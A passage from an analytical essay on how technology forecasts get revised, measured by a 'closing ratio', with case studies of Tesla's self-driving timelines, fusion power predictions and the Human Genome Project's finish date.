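The wait fell from 24 months in December 2015 to 11 months in January 2026. This is a drop of 13 months over 121 months, or a closing ratio of 0.11. Between November 2018 and January 2026, the wait fell by only two months, a ratio of 0.02.

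A belief in a constant hazard could justify a ratio near 0, but it is a weak justification here. If the median wait had really been one year ever since November 2018, the chance of eight years passing without an arrival would be 1 in 256. A forecaster who reasoned well would have given up the one-year figure long before then.

The record also contains one sharp move toward earlier dates. In October 2014 Musk expected a car you could sleep in by 2023, and a year later he expected full autonomy in 2018, a closing ratio of about 6. Part of that jump may come from a narrower milestone, since the 2015 forecast covered only the technology. Two months later he cut the wait from three years to two, again a ratio of 6. The strongest signal of acceleration in the series thus came at the end of 2015, yet eleven years later the milestone still hasn't arrived. The 2014 date was much less wrong than the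 ones that replaced it. Measured from 2014, the overall ratio is about 0.7, so how bad the record looks depends largely on the starting point.

Comparing two forecasts from the same year does not reveal the slippage. In April, July and September 2025, Musk gave the end of 2025 as the date for one version or another of driverless Teslas, which is a ratio of 1. In January 2026, the date moved to the end of 2026. In July 2023, he had likewise repeated the deadline he gave in May.

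### The rest of the industry

Other carmakers gave early dates too. Before 2020, Greentech Media reported that the research firm BNEF had gathered forecasts from their public statements, which put the start of commercial deployment around 2020 for Level 4 cars and about five years later for Level 5. But at an industry summit, nearly three quarters of the mobility insiders who answered a live poll thought that US consumers would not be able to buy a Level 5 car before 2030. In a J.D. Power survey covered by Just Auto, industry experts expected robotaxis to be in widespread public use no earlier than 2025, and fully autonomous cars to be sold to private buyers at least 12 years after the survey.

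These are single forecasts, so they have no closing ratio. McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed people in the industry in 2021, 2023 and 2025. It has a commercial interest in the subject, since its explainer on self-driving cars directs readers to its automotive practice. The respondents also have a commercial interest. All 75 executives in the first survey, *What's next for autonomous vehicles?*, worked for companies developing autonomous driving.

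| Milestone | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2029 or 2030 | 2030 |
| Fully autonomous trucks | 2026 or later | 2028–2031 | 2032 |
| Level 4 city driving in private cars (pilots) | – | 2030 | 2032 |
| Average slip since the last survey | – | 2–3 years | 1–2 years |
| Closing ratio implied by that slip | – | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 |

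Over the four years the dates slipped by three to five years, so the overall ratio is about 0, much the same as Musk's. McKinsey's 2023 article, *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, gave the robotaxi date as "by 2030", but the 2025 article, *Where to next?*, puts the 2023 answer at 2029. If "2026 or later" is read as 2026, the robotaxi ratio goes from −1 in the first interval to 1 in the second using 2030, and from −0.5 to 0.5 using 2029. Because the surveys are only two years apart, a one-year difference in rounding can change the ratio by 0.5.

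Later forecasts for private cars are far more modest than the carmakers' old consensus. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of work by BCG and the World Economic Forum, forecasts that only around 4% of new personal cars sold by 2035 will have Level 4 features. The carmakers had pointed to Level 5, a harder standard, a decade earlier.

### What had arrived by December 2026

Driverless taxis are ordinary in some American cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its service in 14 US cities by September 2026, as Compton reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). That month it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). These are Level 4 cars, which drive themselves only inside the areas where the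 company operates.

Tesla started its own service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, and began removing the monitors in January 2026. By late November it was running cars without a monitor in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, though mostly in parts of those cities. In the San Francisco Bay Area a safety driver still sits in every car.

Private owners have received much less. Mercedes and Honda have sold cars with Level 3 systems, but when Business Report described the Mercedes system, it worked only up to 60 km/h in conditions such as heavy traffic. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, is a Level 2 system. Tesla announced in 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, but in April 2026 Musk admitted that cars with its Hardware 3 computer would never drive unsupervised, as Teslarati recounts in *Tesla FSD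 HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

| Forecast | Due | Early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hands-off Tesla drive from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not do it by then | Missed |
| Paid Tesla rides with nobody supervising in the car | 2020 | Limited service since January 2026 | Met late |
| Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,500 on the Texas register | Missed |
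| A Tesla whose owner can sleep on the way | 2017 to 2025, depending on the forecast | Owners must still supervise | Missed |
| Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | End of 2025, in certain areas | Second quarter of 2027, inside Tesla's Robotaxi network | Redefined |
| Commercial Level 4 service | Around 2020 | Robotaxis in many cities, few of them from carmakers | Met in another form |

The redefinition in the fifth row is easy to overlook. In October 2026 Tesla's head of AI gave the second quarter of 2027 for unsupervised driving in customers' cars, but UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) explains that owners could only add their cars to a network managed by Tesla, in zones where its robotaxis already run. In mid-November Musk wrote that trials might begin the next month. Putting both dates in one series would make the wait appear to shrink from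 about seven months to one, even though the earlier date is for trials and the later one for a general opening. Tesla also planned to sell private buyers "a few" of its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, in December. Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* reports that these too will work only in certain zones, and that Musk conceded Tesla hadn't finished the software an owner needs to rescue a stuck car.

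### The planning fallacy

People often expect things to turn out better for them than they do, a tendency called *optimism bias*. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named a more specific tendency, the *planning fallacy*, in which people are confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Musk fits this description fairly well. Reuters' *Factbox-Elon Musk's late and unfulfilled Tesla promises* (2025) mentions that he calls himself pathologically optimistic, and in October 2024, while giving a new time frame, he said that he tends to be a little optimistic about them.

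*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured the effect in 37 psychology students close to finishing their honors theses. An interviewer phoned each student and asked for their most accurate prediction of when they would submit, then for the dates they would expect if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

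| Prediction | Average predicted | Average actual | Finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 55.5 days | 10.8% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 48.7% |

Fewer than half the students finished by their own worst-case date. The averages slightly understate the delays, because they leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. Still, students who predicted a longer wait usually took longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, so a biased forecaster can be right about which of two jobs will take more time.

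Buehler and colleagues asked each student for a date only once in this study, so it has no revisions to examine. Their later experiments suggest why people keep underestimating how long work will take. When students thought aloud while predicting, they mostly described how the work ahead would go and seldom considered how long earlier work had taken. They blamed past failures on outside causes that were temporary and specific to the occasion. If each missed date has its own explanation, people never have a reason to allow more time for the next. The bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction. Observers predicting someone else's finishing time overestimated it. Applying these findings to a new technology is a leap, because the students knew what a finished thesis looked like, while nobody had built a driverless car that works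 everywhere.

### What a steady bias does to the revisions

Suppose a technology will arrive in 2040 and a forecaster always predicts half the true wait. In 2020 she says ten years, so her date is 2030. In 2024 the true wait is 16 years, she says eight, and her date is 2032. In 2030 she says 2035. Her date moves back by half a year every year until the technology arrives, which gives a closing ratio of 0.5.

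Her bias is easy to undo if it really is constant. Divide the stated wait by the closing ratio, and in 2024 you get 8/0.5 = 16 years, which is correct. The same works for any other fraction, since someone who states a third of the true wait has a ratio of one third. (This is the extension of the line to the diagonal in another form.)

A second forecaster always subtracts five years. She says 2035 in 2020, in 2024 and in 2030, so her closing ratio is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. The bias doesn't show in her revisions until 2035, when her date passes without an arrival and she has to change her forecast.

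The two forecasters also react differently to news. If a discovery moves the true date from 2040 to 2037, the forecaster who subtracts five years moves her date by three years, from 2035 to 2032. The one who halves the wait moves hers by only a year and a half. The first forecaster therefore gives the better measure of the news, even though we can't see her bias in the ratio. Because the second, whose bias is visible there, understates the news, it makes sense to compare her new ratio with her usual 0.5 instead of with 1.

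This correction needs care with real records. An unbiased forecaster with the equal-chance belief also has a ratio of 0.5, so the correction would move her forecast to 2060, the last year she thinks possible. For Musk, the result depends heavily on where the record starts. Dividing his 11-month wait in January 2026 by his ratio since December 2015 gives an arrival in mid-2034, while using his ratio since November 2018 gives 2065. The correction also assumes that he always states the same fraction of the true wait. If he did, his stated wait would shrink as the technology got nearer, but it has stayed at around a year since 2018.

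### Who gains from an early date

Musk and other company heads may have reasons to give early dates even if their private expectations are sound. Investors are the most obvious audience. Shortly before Tesla's Austin launch, Fortune (2025) quoted an analyst who thought the company could be worth $2 trillion by the end of 2026 if all went well. Musk's pay also depends on the product, since his 2025 award includes a milestone of ten million active FSD subscriptions. Teslarati reports 1.74 million for the third quarter of 2026. Some customers paid over $10,000 for the software in advance, which makes more sense if the car will soon drive itself. Engineers presumably prefer to join a company that is about to succeed, and a company that expects to be first may discourage rivals.

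Not all of these pressures affect revisions. If the wish to impress investors or recruits is equally strong every year, it distorts the date, but its effect on the revision varies. By the arithmetic above, taking off a constant number of years doesn't change the revision, while taking off a constant share makes the date recede steadily. Only a pressure that changes between two forecasts distorts the revision in a way that could be mistaken for news about the technology. A company about to raise money, for example, has extra reason to bring a date forward. According to flyingpenguin's *Technopuff of Broken Promises*, a blog very hostile to Musk, Tesla raised capital ten days after its robotaxi pitch, though timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. A rival's announcement can also lead a company to bring its date forward. If customers have already paid, admitting a delay may bring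 demands for refunds, so a company may keep its date until the deadline has passed and then move it all at once. Musk's dates follow this pattern within each year, but so would those of an honest optimist who stayed hopeful until December.

A company that wants to sell a driver-assistance system without an autonomous-vehicle permit has to stress to regulators that the driver remains in charge. flyingpenguin claims that Tesla's lawyers assured California's Department of Motor Vehicles in writing that the product would remain driver assistance, while Musk told investors that the driver was about to become optional. Anyone compiling a series of forecasts should therefore separate statements by audience, or a change of audience will look like a revision.

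It is also unclear whether Musk's dates are forecasts. According to Jalopnik, Tesla's lawyers have argued in court that the "self-driving" in the product's name was merely aspirational. In 2024 a judge dismissed a suit by Tesla investors after accepting that Musk's statements were corporate puffery. On that view, the dates are targets, and their closing ratio shows how the company's ambitions changed. CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* takes the other side and doubts that Musk was lying to raise the share price.

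The dates alone can't show whether forecasters were sincerely optimistic or promoting their companies, since both may produce the same dates. There is some evidence for each explanation in the wider industry. Carmakers' public statements pointed to Level 5 in 2025, while most insiders polled at the summit expected to wait until at least 2030, which suggests that public dates tend to be too early. In McKinsey's first survey, people from start-ups, which depend heavily on raising money, gave earlier dates than people from established companies, although optimists may also be more likely to join start-ups. But the dates in McKinsey's surveys also slipped by about a year per year, even though McKinsey publishes pooled answers, which do little for any one company's share price, so incentives are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

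### The cars improved while the dates slipped

In the forecasters' defense, the technology did advance. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says that deployment predictions have tended to be too optimistic but that the technology has advanced considerably. In 2021, robotaxi services were just beginning in a few markets. By the time McKinsey published its third survey, they were giving more than 700,000 fully autonomous rides a week worldwide, yet respondents still moved their dates back.

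The closing ratio measures surprise, so a ratio of 0 from 2021 to 2025 means only that robotaxis spread more slowly than executives had expected, not that their growth slowed.

Tesla's mileage counts are less informative than they look. The company had recorded 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July 2026 and a million by 3 September, but Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) notes that the jump followed a decision to remove safety monitors from most cars. Miles driven with a monitor aboard don't count toward the total, however well the car drives. In December Tesla claimed ten million "autonomous" miles, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether that included supervised miles. By then Waymo had driven more than 200 million.

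The surveys also suggest that the dates slipped because respondents had underestimated the work involved. Between 2021 and 2023, they raised their estimates of the investment needed before a first commercial launch by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of vehicle. The estimate for robotaxis roughly doubled to more than $5 billion. By 2025, cost estimates for robotaxis had risen only slightly further, while those for trucks, which were further from commercial use, had risen by another 50% to 60%. The average slip in dates also shrank, from two or three years to one or two. Robotaxi services were expanding at the time, so the smaller slip may reflect real progress, but three surveys with dates rounded to the year are weak evidence.

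## Fusion power: forty years of quoted predictions

Musk's dates show how one person's opinion changed, whereas the usual record for fusion power consists of remarks by dozens of people, most of whom appear in it once. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, and researchers have been trying to make electricity from it since the 1950s. According to an old joke, fusion power is always 30 years away. If the joke were true, the closing ratio would be 0, which a constant hazard could produce even if the forecasters made no errors. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) compares the joke with four decades of publications and concludes that it is wrong and that progress towards fusion is accelerating. The paper's data support the first conclusion much better than the second.

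### From 45 texts to two curves

Takeda and colleagues searched three databases for texts on fusion energy, combining the subject with terms such as "years away", "always years", "breakthrough" and "feasible". They included reports, editorials and conference papers alongside journal articles, and found 45 texts published between 1986 and 2022. From each they took a remark about timing and converted it into a number of years, using the midpoint of any range, so "10 or 20 years away" counts as 15. They then sorted the remarks by whether they referred to a demonstration plant, the first to send fusion power to the grid, or to the first commercial plant. When this was unclear, they decided from the context.

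This gave 23 waits for a first plant and 26 for a commercial one. To each set they fitted a straight line, which assumes that the wait changes at a constant rate, and a curve, which lets the rate vary. Their summary uses the curve for a first plant, which was 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 twenty years ago, 27.8 ten years ago and 17.8 "now". These are the curve's values for 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, so we can turn them into dates:

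| Year | Wait | Forecast date | Closing ratio since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 | – |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 | −0.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 | 0.05 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 | 1.0 |

Takeda and colleagues call the last decade accelerated. The predicted wait fell by ten years over that decade, so the predicted date stayed at about 2040. This was an improvement on the previous two decades, when the date slipped by 19 years and then by almost ten. Over the full thirty years, the wait shrank by only a year and a half, or 0.05 years for each year that passed, which is very close to the zero implied by the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away.

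The curve bends further at the end. Its forecast date peaks at 2041 around 2017 and then moves earlier, and by 2022 the ratio is about 1.5. This steady rise in the ratio is built into the curve's shape, because on a parabola the ratio changes by the same amount every year (here it rises by 0.09). Extended backwards, the same parabola gives a wait of zero in 1981.

### Shorter waits, later dates

The straight lines are easier to interpret. The predicted wait for a first plant shrinks by 0.25 years per year, and the wait for a commercial plant by 0.43. One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the next sentence and the results table have them right, and the listed quotations yield the same figures as the table. These are closing ratios of 0.25 and 0.43, so the forecast date still recedes by nine months a year for first plants and almost seven months a year for commercial ones, though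 Takeda and colleagues take the falling waits as evidence against the cynics.

Neither slope is statistically significant. If there were no trend, scatter alone would produce a slope at least this steep 21% of the time for first plants (p = 0.21) and 17% for commercial ones (p = 0.17). The curves are significant (p = 0.017 and 0.004) and are the main statistical support for a change of pace.

For first plants, however, that support depends on one text, a 1989 report with the words "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away". The sentence is in the past tense, so it may refer to somebody's earlier hopes. The other 22 quotations date from 2000 or later, so the 19.3 years for 1992 comes from the fitted curve, not from anyone writing at the time. If we drop the 1989 text, the slope of the straight line steepens from −0.25 to −0.57 and becomes significant (p = 0.02), while the bend is no longer significant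 (p = 0.28). On this reading, the predicted wait has shrunk fairly steadily since 2000, by a little over half a year per year, with no clear sign of acceleration.

### Jokes counted as forecasts

A more basic problem is that many of the quotations are not forecasts. At least twelve of the 45 texts repeat some version of the joke that fusion is always decades away, and eleven of those are among the 26 predicted waits for commercial fusion. One of them, Francis Chen's 2011 book *An Indispensable Truth*, was recorded as a forecast of 50 years, although its description promises to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away.

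Takeda and colleagues knew that they were counting second-hand remarks. They reasoned that an author can choose which saying to quote, so one who writes "50 years" is probably more pessimistic than one who writes "30". This may be partly right, but the number in the joke could also change through fashion. In their table, the number is 25 or 30 years in 1986, 50 in every version from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 on. The commercial curve has much the same shape, with a peak of 53 years in 2001.

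That peak matters because the commercial series seems to show acceleration after it. The wait quoted in 2001 was 53 years, which gives a date of 2054. The four commercial quotations from 2018 to 2020 all say 30 years, which gives a date of about 2049. The wait therefore fell by 23 years over about 18 years, a ratio of about 1.3. But three of the four quotations are the joke, and the fourth says "at least 30 years", which is a lower limit and not a best guess.

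Collections of old predictions are prone to *selective quotation*, because they can only include what somebody wrote down and others could find, and memorable predictions are easier to find. The search terms made this worse here. A phrase like "always years" tends to find the cliché, while a careful estimate such as "operation in the late 2030s" may never use the words "years away". The effect on a closing ratio depends on which predictions people like to repeat. A joke that always gives the same number of years has a ratio of 0 regardless of technical progress, and a joke whose number drops from 50 to 30 can be mistaken for progress.

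Removing the jokes doesn't overturn the result, though. A line fitted to the 15 remaining commercial quotations has a slope of −0.60, close to the −0.57 for first plants since 2000, but with so few points the slope is still not significant (p = 0.23).

Other entries are doubtful for different reasons. The data include both the 2005 and 2012 editions of one book, which each say that a plant could be supplying the grid "within 30 years", so the forecast date moved from 2035 to 2042 although nobody had revised the sentence. One 2005 article appears twice in the commercial series, with waits of 70 and 50 years. A 2020 text gives 2035 as the earliest date for a burning plasma, which is fuel kept hot largely by its own reactions, but this is recorded as a forecast of a power plant. Sorting by context also separated near-identical remarks, so "always 30 years away" was classed as a remark about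 commercial plants in a 2020 article and about a first plant in a 2021 one.

Personal recollections are also selective, because people remember round numbers and broken promises better than sober estimates. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls from 60 years of briefings in the field that the reactor was said to be 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and 30 when they were 30. That would be a ratio of −1, the same as for a forecaster who expects the remaining wait to equal the time already spent.

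Takeda also has a stake in the answer. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* (2026), he describes himself as a co-founder of the fusion engineering company Kyoto Fusioneering. The review lists only his university affiliation, but the company dates from 2019, so the connection presumably predates the review. This doesn't make the data wrong, and the review prints every quotation so readers can check them, but it is a reason to examine the word "accelerating" more carefully.

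### Asking the companies every year

A better record would come from asking the same people the same question at regular intervals. The Fusion Industry Association, the trade body for private fusion companies, has come closer to this since 2021 with a yearly survey. One question is when the first fusion plant anywhere will deliver electricity to the grid.

| Survey | Companies taking part | First plant by 2035 | First plant by the end of the 2030s |
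|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 | – | 83% |
| 2022 | 33 | 18 companies | 93% |
| 2023 | 43 | 25 of 40 answers (63%) | 88% |
| 2024 | 45 | 26 of 37 answers (70%) | 89% |
| 2025 | 53 | 24 of 45 answers (53%) | 84% |
| 2026 | 56 | – | 71% |

The first two percentages come from The Engineer's *Investment increases in global fusion industry* (2022). The 88% comes from a slide in *The Global Fusion Industry* (2024) by Holland, the association's chief executive.

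The dates held up to 2024, when the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2024* (2024) reported, "We have not seen timelines slip." A year later they had slipped, at least on this question. The association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025) has eight more answers than the year before, but the number for 2035 or earlier fell from 26 to 24. New companies alone can't explain the drop, because adding their answers could not lower the count. At least two companies must have moved their answer back or stopped giving one.

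The answers come in five-year brackets, so the median date has to be estimated. If we spread the answers evenly within each bracket, the median was in the second half of 2034 in the 2023 survey, early 2034 in the 2024 survey and the second half of 2035 in the 2025 survey. The closing ratio was well above 1 in the first year, about −0.4 in the second and about 0.5 over the two years together. The no-news drift should be tiny, since almost nobody had expected a plant by 2025.

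The fall to 71% in 2026 may reflect a change in counting rather than a second slip. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) gives the figure as a share of the companies surveyed, and 40 out of 56 is 71%. In 2025, 38 companies chose a date up to 2040, which was 84% of the 45 that answered but 72% of the 53 that took part. As a share of all participants, then, the figure has barely changed. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) presents the same 71% as a rise in confidence from the "over two-thirds" who named the 2030s in 2021. But the 2021 figure leaves out companies that expected a plant even earlier, and the comparable figure is The Engineer's 83%.

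Membership changes a good deal between surveys. Thirteen companies joined and three dropped out for the 2023 edition. For the 2026 edition, six joined and three withdrew, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). New entrants can push the industry's average date back even if no company changes its own. For example, if ten companies start in 2021 and promise a plant in 2031, and ten more start in 2025 and promise one in 2035, the average date moves from 2031 to 2033 in four years, a ratio of 0.5.

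The survey also asks when each company expects to deliver power itself, and those answers have moved the other way. The share naming 2035 or earlier rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 and 76% in 2025. In 2025, 31 companies expected to be supplying the grid by 2035, while only 24 expected anyone in the world to be doing so. Skipped questions could explain the whole gap only if at least seven of the eight companies that didn't answer the question about the world were among the 31. More likely, some companies gave an official date for their own plant and a more candid one for the field. Commercial incentives affect both answers, but they affect the answer about the field less, which makes it the better series to watch.

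The survey also offers a natural test of how forecast dates react to a breakthrough. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser laboratory in California, got about three megajoules of energy out of a fuel target after putting about two in, not counting the far larger amount of electricity the lasers used. It was the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than the target received. The Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2023* (2023) called it a "Wright brothers' moment". Yet the share of companies expecting a plant by the end of the 2030s fell from 93% to 88%. The number expecting one before 2035 rose from 18 to 25, partly because more companies replied, but their share rose only from 55% to 58%. The companies may have already allowed for the result, or most of them may have thought it had little to do with their own machines, since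 only nine of the 43 used the same general approach.

Individual companies' dates have been steady, though some are vague. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft from a plant expected by 2028, and the 2025 report still gives 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has raised more than $2 billion, has kept to the "early 2030s" for its first power plant. In 2023 it also planned to have SPARC, the machine meant to show net energy first, running in 2025. In Gizmodo's 2026 article, Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded the company Terra Fusion, still expected the first announcement of net energy from a magnetic machine "in the next few years". A date as vague as "early 2030s" can stay the same despite a delay of that kind. According to Physics World, General Fusion, which listed its shares in 2026, expects to complete its test program in 2028.

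### Dates that depended on money

People in the field usually answer the joke that fusion is always decades away by saying that the work needed to meet the earlier dates was never funded. In 1976 the US government's fusion program drew up a plan with several schedules, each for a different level of funding, and the budgets required for the early dates never came. In its 2024 report, the Fusion Industry Association concedes that fusion is hard but blames past delays even more on promised funding that never arrived. If this is right, forecast dates have moved back more because of political decisions about funding than because of the physics.

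If work proceeds in proportion to funding, underfunding alone lowers the closing ratio to the share of the full budget that engineers receive. Suppose engineers in 1980 need 15 years at full funding, but get a third of the money and do a third of the work. By 1983 they have done one year's worth, so they forecast 14 more years, still assuming full funding from then on. Their date has moved from 1995 to 1997, and the ratio is one third. With no money, the ratio is 0.

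A shortage of money can account for any ratio between 0 and 1, including the 0.57 for first plants since 2000, but it can't by itself account for a ratio below 0, such as the one Turchi remembers. The wait grows only if the job turns out to be bigger than expected, the team loses ground, or the engineers stop assuming that full funding will come. In that last case their estimate jumps once, from 14 years to 42, and then shrinks again. Fusion teams could plausibly lose ground, since Romero Talamás says that many researchers left the field when money was short, taking their practical experience with them, and didn't return when funding came back.

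The funding argument is harder to apply to ITER, the international experiment under construction in France, because governments have kept paying for it. One of the texts in the Takeda review, from 2004, placed ITER in the 2010s. US ITER's *Fusion Ecosystem* (2026) puts the start of research operations in 2034. That gives a ratio between about −0.1 and 0.3, depending on whether we count from the start or the end of the 2010s. Money and management may explain some of the delay in a project with so many partners, but cancelled budgets can't explain all of it.

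The private companies, by contrast, did get more money. Total investment grew from $1.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2025 and $14.2 billion in 2026. The 2024 report had warned that the industry would miss its targets if funding grew by only $1 billion a year, but it grew by $2.6 billion and $4.5 billion in the next two years. If money were the main obstacle, we might expect the forecast date of the first plant to move closer, but in 2025 it moved back. That year, the companies ranked achieving sufficient energy gain as their top near-term challenge. A Belfer Center commentary likewise stresses how difficult even the easiest fusion reaction has proved over nearly seventy years of costly research.

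This doesn't refute the funding reply, because the companies may have counted on even more. In the 2025 survey, 29 of them estimated how much more money they needed to deliver a plant. The median was just under $700 million, and the total was more than $77 billion, eight times what the whole industry had raised. Today's dates in the 2030s therefore depend on funding, as the American dates of 1976 did. But the 1976 plan listed a budget beside each date, while the survey shows the companies' dates and financial needs in separate charts, so an outsider can't tell which dates should move if the money falls short.

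## The Human Genome Project: a finish date that was moved up and met

The Human Genome Project received most of the money its planners asked for and finished early, whereas fusion researchers blame much of their delay on a lack of money. The project was a publicly funded international effort to *sequence* human DNA, which means reading its roughly three billion chemical units (*bases*) in order. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy launched it in October 1990. Congress was told at the outset that the project would cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), a press release from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the NIH institute that led the American work.

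| Moment | Finish date | Remaining wait | Closing ratio since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1990, official start | End of 2005 | 15¼ years | – |
| October 1993, second plan | End of 2005 | 12¼ years | 1 |
| Autumn 1995, progress report | End of 2005 | 10¼ years | 1 |
| October 1998, third plan | End of 2003 | 5¼ years | 1.7 |
| April 2003, completion | – | 0 | 1.2 |

Between 1990 and 1998, the remaining wait fell by ten years while eight years passed, a closing ratio of 1.25. The finish date changed only once in that period. In 1993, *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, by Collins and Galas, kept the 2005 date on condition that sequencing technology alone immediately receive $100 million a year. Francis Collins, who led the NIH side of the project from 1993, reported in *Evolution of a Vision* in the autumn of 1995 that the project had met or exceeded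 most of its goals under budget, and he still gave 2005. The project's leaders moved the date to 2003 in the plan they presented in September 1998 and published in October.

That plan also called for a less accurate "working draft" covering at least 90% of the genome by the end of 2001. The project's leaders later moved this target up to the spring of 2000, and announced the draft on 26 June 2000. The draft took 20 months from the plan's publication instead of the forecast 38, so the forecast wait was 1.9 times the actual one.

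### What an observer could have concluded in 1998

Extending the line from 1990 to 1998 would have predicted completion at the end of 2002, about four months too early. The method was far more accurate here than for the Webb telescope, but this was partly luck, since a line through only the 1995 and 1998 dates gives late 2001.

The state of the work in October 1998 would have made most observers doubt even 2003. After eight years the laboratories had finished about 180 million human bases, or 6% of the total. (Russo reports in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* that Robert Waterston, who ran one of the largest sequencing centers, later put the share at 10%. Waterston may have counted unfinished sequence.) The laboratories could finish about 90 million bases a year, and at that rate the rest would have taken 31 years. The plan called for a capacity of at least 500 million a year by 2003. Even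 if the laboratories had reached that capacity immediately, they would have needed 5.6 years, slightly more than they had. The new date therefore depended on growth that hadn't happened yet.

An observer would also have known that the public project had a rival. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would "substantially complete" the sequence in three years. The company expected its capacity to exceed the whole world's, according to Nextgov's *DNA decoding draws competition* (1998). Four months later the public project moved up its own finish date, and The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* (1998) presented the change as a response to the company.

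The project's leaders disagreed. Goodman (1998), in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, reports that Collins conceded that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect" but insisted that the public centers would keep the new date even if Celera gave up. Richard Gibbs, who ran the center at Baylor College of Medicine, said that the public project had been ready for such a move for some time. Goodman adds that earlier publications had already shown the project to be two years ahead of schedule. Many people in the private sector remained unconvinced.

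There is good evidence that insiders thought an earlier finish was possible long before Celera existed. Waterston proposed finishing much sooner, with a rough draft first, in an email dated to 1994 by *Sequencing proposal*, a Wellcome Collection catalogue entry for the papers of the British sequencing leader John Sulston. In *The Common Thread*, Sulston (2002) recalls that the plan would have raised each laboratory's output to 200 million bases a year, from ten million or fewer. But Collins turned down a request to start sequencing at full speed and chose to fund pilot projects first. Celera seems mainly to have affected when the leaders adopted a faster plan, since Waterston had already proposed one.

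### Machines, money and a rival

Output had certainly risen by 1998, and it rose much faster afterwards.

| When | Sequencing output |
|---|---|
| 1995 | The roundworm team does 14 million bases a year, up from 2 million |
| October 1998 | Laboratories worldwide can finish 90 million bases a year |
| Before spring 2000 | The public project passes one billion human bases |
| June 2000 | The draft covers 90% of the gene-containing part |

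Smaglik's *A Billion Base Pairs, Times Two* reported the billion base pairs, along with a similar announcement from Celera. The fifteenfold rise from 6% to 90% in 20 months overstates the progress, because the 6% was finished sequence and most of the 90% was not. NHGRI puts the finished share of the draft at 28%, about a quarter of the gene-containing part of the genome, or some 700 million bases. Counting only finished sequence, the laboratories completed about 300 million bases a year between the two dates, more than three times their capacity in 1998.

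Cost had changed less. The planners of 1990 hoped to reach 50 cents a base by 1996, and in late 1998 the large centers were still averaging about 50 cents. The plan's target was no more than 25 cents within five years. So the earlier finish date did not follow an unexpected fall in cost.

New machines explain part of the later surge. Lambright (2002), in *Managing “Big Science”*, a management history of the project, recounts that Perkin-Elmer's subsidiary Applied Biosystems completed a much faster sequencer in January 1998. The firm believed the sequencer would ensure that the project met its 2005 deadline. If the firm was right, the sequencer alone was enough to meet that deadline, but moving the deadline earlier required more than the sequencer.

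The effect of funding is harder to assess. US spending on the project grew only 19%, from $304 million in 1998 to $361 million in 2000, which can't by itself explain a tripling of output. But spending also shifted heavily towards sequencing. Collins stopped the mapping work that had taken up much of the early budget and concentrated funds on a few centers, so that five of them, including one in Britain, did 85% of the sequencing. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, doubled its support for Sulston's laboratory to $330 million. The project had kept its 2005 finish date even though its early budgets fell short. According to BioWorld, Collins complained in 1993 that he had to do the project with 60% of the recommended funding, and spending in 1994 and 1995 stayed below the projected needs.

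Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the rivalry from these two causes, because it was tied to both. Celera was founded because of the new sequencer, and the Wellcome Trust announced its extra money within three days of Celera's challenge. The public centers then bought the same machines. As Perkin-Elmer's president put it, "we set off an arms race and we were in the arms business". The influence of competition is clearest in the draft's date. Its first deadline fell in the same year as Celera's, and the project's leaders moved it up again as the contest intensified. Sulston had already seen that private competition might force the public laboratories to sequence more up front and leave the finishing for later.

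### Targets that come true because somebody set them

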